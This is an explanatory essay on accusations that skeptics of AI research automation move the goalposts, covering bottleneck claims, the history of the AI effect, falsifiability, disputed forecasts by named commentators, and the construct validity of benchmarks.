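# Goalpost-moving charges against skeptics of AI research automation

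## What skeptics of AI research automation are accused of

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from writing code to choosing which problems to study. Staff at leading AI laboratories expect much more of it within a few years. Skeptics doubt this, usually on the grounds that AI lacks some particular ability it would need to take over research. One such ability is research taste, or judgment about which problems to study, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Another is continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience after training without losing what was learned before. Critics accuse the skeptics of moving the goalposts by naming a different ability each time an AI system passes a test. The skeptics answer that the tests never measured the ability in question.

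### The stages of AI research

Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho have split AI research into more than 60 tasks across six phases. They did so because the tools economists use to track automation are too coarse to show how close AI is to automating its own development, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts the same phases, sorting the work of the company's AI agents (models that run code and carry out long tasks on their own) into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating.

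In late 2026, AI does most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments at the leading laboratories. It has a growing part in designing experiments and interpreting results, but people still make most of the choices about what to work on. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves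 alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People there still set the priorities, and over the preceding six months they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

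Both companies are reporting on themselves, and some of their numbers are easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had; the comparison with Claude Opus 4, which achieved about a 3-fold speedup on the same test in May 2025, is more informative. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This is consistent with people choosing what to study, but it is weak evidence of that, because such a decision takes few words whoever makes it.

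### Benchmarks and bottleneck claims

Much of the public evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model is given a real codebase and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a report that "AI passed" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

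A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. This often happens below 100%, because question sets contain ambiguous or unsolvable items. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the same pattern more widely, with evaluations meant to be hard for years reaching saturation in months.

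Once a benchmark is saturated, it provides little further evidence for or against progress. Anthropic ran into this problem when it argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests were already saturated, as the evaluation organization METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence.

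A bottleneck claim is a claim that AI will not automate AI research until it gains a specific ability it now lacks. It combines a lack claim (AI does not have the ability), a necessity claim (automation needs it) and a duration claim (gaining it will take a stated time). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, comes close to making all three about continual learning. He holds that current models have no robust way to pick up skills on the job. He finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could work out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he roughly defines as a system that can completely do 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He also thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years.

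### The charge and the counter-charge

The goalpost-moving charge consists of three claims: a skeptic named a test and said or implied that AI would not pass it without a certain ability, AI passed the test, and the skeptic then named another test without conceding that the earlier claim was wrong.

All of this has to be true of the same person. If one skeptic set the old test and another sets the new one, they disagree with each other, but neither has retreated. A skeptic who openly gives up the old claim has changed their mind, perhaps for bad reasons, but that is a different fault from moving the goalposts.

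Critics who make the charge often also argue that AI will probably gain the next ability people think is out of its reach, because it has repeatedly done so before. Anthropic makes this argument without accusing anyone. On its less conservative reading of the evidence, research taste might be one more ability that AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at", as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. This argument could be sound even if every skeptic had scrupulously admitted mistakes, and a skeptic who behaves badly in a debate can still be right about what AI lacks. Proving the charge therefore damages the skeptic's credibility but doesn't show whether AI can gain the ability in question.

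Skeptics reply that the test was a poor proxy for the ability, so passing it settled little. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a bug report to work from, so it doesn't test whether the model can decide which of many bugs deserves a week of work. The first question in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* is the more general one of whether AI can go from narrowly scoped tasks to messier, open-ended jobs. One has to check for each test whether its score supports conclusions about the underlying ability (its construct validity). Still, the skeptics' reply is less convincing when it comes only after the result, because anyone can then say the same of any test. A skeptic who previously treated the test as a good one should explain what has changed.

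### The AI effect

The complaint is much older than the dispute about research automation. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, said that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" would respond "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). People now call this the AI effect. Elsewhere, McCorduck attributed it to the self-image of a generation of Western intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence. She held that the central issue was the social definition of "thinking", not the scientific one.

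The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into a saying around 1970, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). It usually circulates as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The difference matters because the popular version could be a harmless remark about how a research field labels its projects, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its intelligence and must therefore find another name for whatever a machine (or an animal) turns out to do.

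Chess is the standard example, and Hofstadter is the skeptic usually cited. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. He thought that playing so well would take general intelligence, and that a program with it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, in The Spokesman-Review, quotes Hofstadter's comment: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings, and said that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul. In the same report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and proposed a computer that plays the board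 game go, or one that can fill in a tax form without getting an audit. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, as Chabris recounts in *Brave New Chess World*.

Hofstadter did tie mastery of chess to general intelligence, a narrow machine did master chess, and he did move on to music and literature. But he explicitly conceded the point more than a year before Kasparov lost the match, so the charge in its full form fails against its most famous target. A critic can still fairly say that Hofstadter's opinion of machines stayed much the same after he revised his opinion of chess.

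The computer scientist Ernest Davis made an early version of the counter-charge between Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis wrote that Hofstadter's prediction about chess had failed, but that in a deeper sense Hofstadter was "profoundly right". Davis argued that Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, while Kasparov could step outside the game, see where the machine was weak and exploit it. He took Kasparov's victory as proof of the value of such abstraction, and added that the essential point would survive even if a later program beat the best humans. That addition is questionable, because if Kasparov's win counted as evidence for the view, his defeat a year later should have counted at least a little against it. But Davis was right on the narrower question of what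 chess measures, since a program with no general intelligence had reached the top. Hofstadter later remarked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", as quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. He then described "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent. He agreed with them, because it could do nothing except play chess, but rejected their usual argument that it only searched "blindly". He pointed out that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Optimists had been wrong about chess too. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade.

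### Why more depends on it in AI research

The question of whether chess requires thought had little effect on the world, but automating AI research has larger consequences because better AI can speed up the work that produces still better AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that machines smarter than people would bring about an "intelligence explosion". Whether and when anything like this happens depends on whether the remaining bottlenecks are real.

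In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI met the September goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so a researcher would also need the judgment that skeptics say is missing. If that judgment improves along with other abilities, March 2028 may be a reasonable target. Anthropic allows that more computing power and data may not produce a great researcher's judgment, and that this may require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models. Nobody can reliably predict when such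 an idea would arrive. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve, but the skeptics' complaint is about abilities that existing measures miss.

Research could still speed up despite a real bottleneck, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. The maximum speedup is 20 times if choosing directions takes 5% of the original time, and 2 times if it takes half. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work and concludes that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good taste. The formula may overstate the speedup because it assumes that the human share stays fixed.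 Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows, and OpenAI names computing power as a further limit.

### Who the parties are

Some laboratory staff, such as Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, extrapolate from measured trends. They note that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and infer that it could reach several weeks in 2027. The skeptics' views vary much more. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two and calls the goalpost complaint "often fair", though he defends some of the shifting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes much further. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, from December 2024, he argued that enlarging existing models was bringing diminishing returns and that the field needed different methods.

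Marcus wrote that essay to protest a journalist's lumping of skeptics into a single camp that thinks AI is "fake". In it he lists his warnings that he says came true. The one error he concedes is that AI systems beat Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, designed to test common sense) sooner than he had imagined. He also turns the accusation on optimists, complaining that they "never say they're sorry when their predictions are wrong". His example is Cruise, a driverless-car company that spent $9 billion and shut down its robotaxi operation the day before he wrote.

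## Working out what a bottleneck claim predicts

Judging a goalpost-moving charge requires the original claim, with its author, date and exact wording. Critics often work from summaries, which tend to omit the qualifications that determine whether the charge is fair. Online essays also change after publication. In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard posted "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and later retitled it. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. On November 28 Bouchard added a footnote with a new forecast of well under 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. A critic who paired the newer odds with the older date would misstate Bouchard's forecast.

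Survey figures also need careful reading. In the comments under the post, David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the median respondent to its survey gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI systems rival the best human minds and finish years of research in months or less. Bouchard looked up the question and found that respondents were estimating what percentage of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match for events. A respondent could answer 23% without believing that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

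### What would refute each part

The next step is to separate the claim that AI lacks an ability from the claims that automating AI research requires it and that AI will continue to lack it for some time, because different events refute each one. An invented example is "AI will not automate AI research until it has research taste, and that is at least ten years away."

A skeptic who says that AI has no research taste and will take ten years to acquire it is making two claims. A high benchmark score refutes the first claim only if the benchmark measures research taste, which SWE-bench, for example, does not. If AI acquires taste three years later, the first claim was still true when the skeptic made it, and only the ten-year estimate was wrong.

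Only AI that automated research while still lacking taste would refute the necessity claim. Anything less is indirect evidence, though it can be strong. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes evidence of this kind. In late 2025 coding agents became good enough for programmers to leave them alone with large projects, although Wiblin could find "literally no progress" on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. He credits the improvement to more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), which made errors rarer at each step of a long task. If every step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. So a weakness that looks like a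 missing ability can shrink just because errors become rarer.

This is strong evidence against the claim that useful coding agents required continual learning. It is weaker evidence against the claim that automating AI research requires it, because coding is only one part of research. Wiblin himself warns that the messier parts could lag behind software engineering by many years.

The duration claim can fail only if the skeptic gave a date, because "a long way off" sets no deadline. Some skeptics argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore distant. Scott Alexander disputes that inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots) will never become AGI, and asks how long a new paradigm should take.

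His answer uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable advance came *t* years ago, one version of the rule gives a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that the next is more than *s* years away. The median wait is then *t* years, and there is a 25% chance of an advance within *t*/3 years. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as important as that is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five.

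The rule uses only the time since the last advance, and it would give too short a wait if AGI needed several advances in succession. But Alexander is right that needing another advance doesn't imply a long wait, so a skeptic who expects a long wait has to argue for it separately.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Many goalpost-moving charges depend on confusing two claims about an ability X. If X is necessary, AI cannot automate research without it. If X is sufficient, AI will automate research once it has X. They fail in different circumstances:

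| What happens | "X is necessary" | "X is sufficient" |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks X and people still do the research | Survives | Survives |
| AI gains X and automates research | Survives | Survives |
| AI gains X but people still do the research | Survives | Fails |
| AI automates research without X | Fails | Survives |

AI mastering X therefore doesn't refute either claim by itself. Suppose a skeptic said that automation needed X, AI gained X, and the skeptic now says that automation also needs Y. The two statements are consistent if the skeptic only ever called X necessary, since research may need both. The new statement is a retreat if the skeptic called X the last obstacle or the only thing missing, because that implies that X would be sufficient when added to what AI could already do. A critic should look for such wording in the skeptic's original statement.

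The third row also needs a time limit. Laboratories may take years to work out how to use X after AI gains it, so without a stated limit, a person who calls X sufficient can always answer that automation is still coming. The claim is then as hard to refute as a bottleneck claim with no date.

### Popper, Duhem and Quine

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He also stressed that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse holds for "there is a black swan somewhere", which one black swan would prove but no finite search could refute.

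A necessity claim such as "No AI without continual learning will automate AI research" is falsifiable even though it has no date, because it rules out a definite event. "AI will get there eventually" rules out nothing that anyone could observe by a given day. Probabilistic forecasts are hard to fit into Popper's account of falsifiability, because a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is logically compatible with the event happening. Popper recognized this and held that scientists have to adopt a rule for treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as ruled out.

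A prediction can also fail without revealing why. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and on other theories. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to knowledge in general. Their shared conclusion is called the Duhem-Quine thesis. If a hypothesis *H* and assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ together imply an observation that doesn't occur, then at least one of the three is false, but the result doesn't identify which.

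Suppose a skeptic predicts that no AI system will pass a certain research benchmark without continual learning, and then one does. The benchmark may not have required continual learning, or the harness may have supplied a substitute, such as a file of notes that the model rereads. The answers may have been in the training data. Or the skeptic may have been wrong about what research needs. A critic who says the skeptic's central belief has failed has chosen one of these explanations, as has a skeptic who blames the benchmark. Each needs independent evidence, such as a run without the notes file. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, proposed judging changes made to save a theory from a failed prediction by whether they predict anything new.

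### Casey Newton's portrait of Gary Marcus

These distinctions are easily lost, as they were in the dispute that prompted Marcus's complaint about lumping skeptics together. In December 2024, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, by the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer, divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence is "unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever" and that LLMs will soon fade like NFTs and DAOs, two cryptocurrency crazes.

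Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this was not his view. "I always say that AGI will come, just not soon", he wrote, adding that he had told Newton so by email the day before. He also said that he wants LLMs to become one tool among many in hybrid systems, and that he has never predicted they would disappear.

The record supports Marcus on AGI. Newton's own essay contradicts the "if ever" when it later reports that Marcus believes powerful AI will arrive, though probably not from generative AI. Newton had read "not yet" as "never". That changes what would refute the claim, because success at any date disproves "never", but only an early success disproves "not soon".

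Marcus's complaint is weaker on LLMs. Newton quotes his earlier statement that AI "will soon flame out" and one from a year before that, that the generative AI field "at least at current valuations, could come to a fairly swift end". The older remark is hedged and concerns what investors will pay, but the newer one has no such limit as Newton quotes it, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean that the technology was a craze.

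The remark "will soon flame out" gives no date and no measure of flaming out, so a critic would have to supply both before calling it a failed prediction. As the industry grows, there are fewer readings of "soon" under which the remark could still prove true. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026.

The same standard applies to the predictions Marcus counts as successes. One is his 2022 warning that scaling (making models better by adding data and computing power) would not hold. Yet according to Wiblin, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Marcus and his critics could disagree about whether this refutes the warning, because the reinforcement learning behind those models could count either as more scaling or as the new approach he had called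 for.

Vague wording causes trouble even for forecasters who try to be precise. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI a roughly 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference by the end of the year. As Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts, AI agents then settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and the blog's author at first thought that AI had met the condition. Readers objected that AI still couldn't explain such results well enough to write the paper. The author now calls the outcome ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". Numerical forecasts make mistakes easier to admit. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) conceded that the figures he had published in March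 2025 for the end of 2026 were too slow.

#### Merging several skeptics into one

Marcus's broader complaint was that Newton had equated a whole field with one person. He named fifteen other critics of LLMs whom Newton had left out, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) describes how the writer Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine groups in place of Newton's two camps. Even skeptics who reject the same technology can disagree about the alternative. Alexander notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, whereas Marcus expects that deep learning will have to be combined with something else.

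Combining different skeptics' claims can make it look as if someone has retreated when nobody has. Suppose one skeptic said in 2022 that AI lacked reasoning, a second said in 2024 that it lacked continual learning, and a third says in 2026 that it lacks research taste. If the three claims are listed together under the heading "skeptics", they look like one person abandoning one position after another.

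Alexander's own version of the goalpost-moving charge, which Newton quotes, switches from one person to a group. In the "AI hype cycle" he described in 2022, somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that a new AI fails at simple tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the "objectors" find harder ones. The switch weakens the charge, which requires the same person to have chosen both the original tasks and the harder ones.

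Newton has better evidence against Marcus individually. Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its everyday reasoning, and by 2023, Newton writes, GPT-4 answered all of Marcus's prompts correctly. Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations. He pointed to a 2020 article in which he and Ernest Davis had named general weaknesses of GPT-3, including causal, physical and psychological reasoning. If his original claim was that models lacked these general abilities, correct answers to the published prompts don't refute it. Correct answers to new problems of the same kind could have, and Marcus would have a stronger defense if he had specified in advance how many a model must solve.

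Skeptics make the same mistake about their opponents. In the comments on Alexander's essay, one reader accused "rationalists" (the online community around his blog, Astral Codex Ten) of defending a 10% or 25% risk from AI when challenged but acting as though catastrophe were nearly certain. Another reader replied that such a group has no single estimate, so one member can argue for 10% and another for 90% without contradiction.

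### Three statements taken apart

Three statements from 2025 show how much a forecast's form affects what can be concluded from it. Ruthenis's statement in *A Bear Case* (2025) has no firm date, while one by Andrej Karpathy, formerly an AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, does. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, records Karpathy's view that "the year of agents" would really take a decade, and that an agent should resemble an employee or intern one would hire. The third statement, by Bouchard, gives odds.

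| | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Karpathy, October 2025 | Bouchard, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No known route to better AI is "sufficient to get us to AGI" | Agents worth hiring will take about a decade | AGI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032 |
| Lack | Staying on course through long, unfamiliar problems | Working as an employee would | Learning quickly from little data |
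| Necessity | AGI needs a different approach | Not part of the quoted claim | AI needs fast learning to do research as people do |
| Duration | "I don't know the timings"; a rough guess of 5 to 15 years | About 2035 | Odds up to a fixed date |
| What would refute it | AGI built with known methods | Such agents arriving much earlier | Strictly, nothing; AGI by 2032 would be strong evidence against it |

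Thane Ruthenis claims that known methods are not sufficient to build AGI. AGI built with those methods would refute the claim at any time, but years without AGI would not prove it. A commenter on *A Bear Case* complained that the observations Ruthenis would accept as evidence against his claim amounted to AGI itself, citing a one-shot solution of the game Pokémon and AI good enough to make human decision-makers unnecessary. Another commenter disagreed, because people had wrongly assumed that chess and the Turing test required general intelligence, and a model might also pass some of Ruthenis's tests without being AGI. But this commenter conceded that the remaining tests are close to AGI, so clear evidence against Ruthenis might come only shortly before AGI.

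Ruthenis did name one earlier warning sign, which was that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of the predictions. It was good to write this down, but Ruthenis gave no threshold for counting mathematics as solved. The proofs of 2026 bring AI closer to meeting the condition, and nobody can tell from the wording whether it already has.

Karpathy soon changed part of his view. In October 2025 he said of agents that "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% to agents in December. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which is true of his view on whether coding agents are useful, but his ten-year forecast set a higher bar. Karpathy still compared the agents' mistakes to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" and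 advised programmers to watch them closely. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October 2026 he thought advanced AI could finish in weeks some work that had taken leading experts years. That makes 2035 look too late, at least for technical work. He announced the change himself, so it doesn't make him guilty of moving the goalposts.

Patel titled the opening part of his interview with Karpathy "AGI is still a decade away". That forecast is separate from a claim about when an agent could do an intern's job, because an agent could do that job without being able to do almost every job. A critic who treats the December reversal as a retraction of the AGI forecast confuses two claims, which is similar to other critics' mistake of treating two people as one.

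Bouchard's post makes several claims besides the odds, and some have held up better than others. The claim about what AI lacks rests on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play. Bouchard allows a human professional a generous 23 years of practice, which means people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The figure comes from one older system, so it doesn't establish the same ratio for language models.

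More recent game results are mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, close to a ten-year-old's time, but the model may have learned about the game in training because it is old and much discussed. In the newer card game Slay the Spire 2, agents with a harness built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. A top player with 50 hours of practice would do far better. So Bouchard's claim that AI learns new things slowly still has some support.

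Bouchard also asked why LLMs had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. The mathematical results of 2026 count strongly against that doubt. They are weaker evidence against the necessity claim, that a system unable to adapt from little data cannot do research "in the sense that a human does research". Bouchard could reply that settling a question someone else posed is only part of a researcher's work, though the qualifying phrase is vague enough to allow many such replies.

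Bouchard infers from the necessity claim that AI cannot give itself the missing ability, because that would take research it can't do. This assumes that AI can do either all of research or none of it. AI that does the coding and runs the experiments could help people work out sooner how to give it the missing ability, even if it could never have worked that out alone.

Bouchard conceded in the comments that probability forecasts like these "can't be practically falsified or settled", but this is only half true. Mathers put the rapid scenario at perhaps 2 or 3%, and Bouchard put it at much less than 1 in 10,000. If the scenario doesn't occur by the end of 2030, Bouchard will have given that outcome a probability of at least 99.99% and Mathers about 97.5%. The ratio is only 1.03, so the result will be almost no evidence for Bouchard's extreme odds over Mathers's low ones. If the scenario does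 occur, Mathers will have given it at least 250 times the probability that Bouchard did, which will be strong evidence against Bouchard's odds.

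## Checking whether a benchmark measures the missing ability

Even when a bottleneck claim is clearly worded and dated, people need a way to tell whether AI has gained the ability. They usually use a benchmark. When a model does well on it, the skeptic may reply that the benchmark never measured the ability. Other people can check this claim about the test. Psychologists have checked such claims about their own tests since the 1950s, and AI researchers have begun to apply the same methods to benchmarks.

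### Construct validity

No instrument measures anxiety or research taste directly, so testers have to infer them from behavior. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to justify such an inference, a process called construct validation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their statement that a test needs this validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of "some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'". This means that no agreed procedure settles how much of the attribute someone has.

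In Cronbach and Meehl's method, the tester starts from a theory of the construct, works out what it implies about scores, and then checks whether the scores fit. A theory of research taste might imply that experienced researchers outscore first-year students, and that high scorers' later projects succeed more often. If the scores don't fit, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may be badly designed, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again.

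The tester also has to define the ability being tested. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its thinking with a person's. A test that suits one may be useless to the other. If two people mean different things by "reasoning", a test score can't settle their dispute about it.

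Benchmark makers often neglect this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks. A language model helped narrow the results, and 29 experts then chose and read the final 445 papers. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted an argument that the design captured what users want as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

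These percentages are rough, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before most benchmarks for research agents existed. The review makes the skeptics' reply plausible for a benchmark picked at random, but it can't show that the reply is correct for the particular benchmark in dispute, since a test may work well even if its makers never published evidence that it does.

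### Agreement between tests, and prediction

Comparing tests provides part of the evidence for construct validity. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores on tests of different abilities. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance outside the test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the first two in 56 benchmarks. They ran 53 models on all of them, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in the same order. They excluded eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Among the other 48, benchmarks meant to measure the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly, as convergent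 validity requires, but benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often did not. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

Even the capability benchmarks had a problem with discriminant validity, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they agreed with each other. Reasoning and knowledge may still be separate abilities. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary go together because both increase with age, and newer models may likewise be better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of such a general factor. Still, given their result, a critic can't show that a model has gained reasoning, as distinct from knowledge, just by pointing to its rank on a reasoning benchmark.

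Sometimes a benchmark seems to measure the wrong thing. In one example from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

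Benchmarks also tended to agree when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, an exact answer in free text, or judging by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement better (regression coefficient 0.275) than sharing an ability did (0.138). Agreement among three benchmarks that all use a model as judge is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may partly come from the judging. Desai and colleagues included only tasks that a model completes in a single response, which leaves out research agents. Their methods would work for agents, but their numbers may not carry over.

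Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that two standard ways of checking validity can give opposite results on the same data. He tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. He used July 2026 data from a public leaderboard, where 96 model configurations had scores on all four benchmarks and on eight others. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

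Zhu's structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. If economic benchmarks measured something distinct, they should have formed their own factor once he removed the general improvement of models over time, but they did not. A single factor dominated the data, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in it.

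His predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. Three factors explained 80.8%, a small gain but more than chance would produce. But the gain depended on the statistical method, and with methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average. Three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special.

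A critic and a skeptic could therefore each cite one of Zhu's tests against the other. He recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid say which test it passed. Even his predictive test only uses benchmarks to predict other benchmarks, which is less than people usually want from predictive validity. A predictive test for AI research automation needs to check whether models that score higher on a research benchmark go on to produce more research that a laboratory can use.

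### How scores and abilities come apart

A skeptic who rejects a benchmark should say what is wrong with it, because different faults need different evidence and become apparent at different times.

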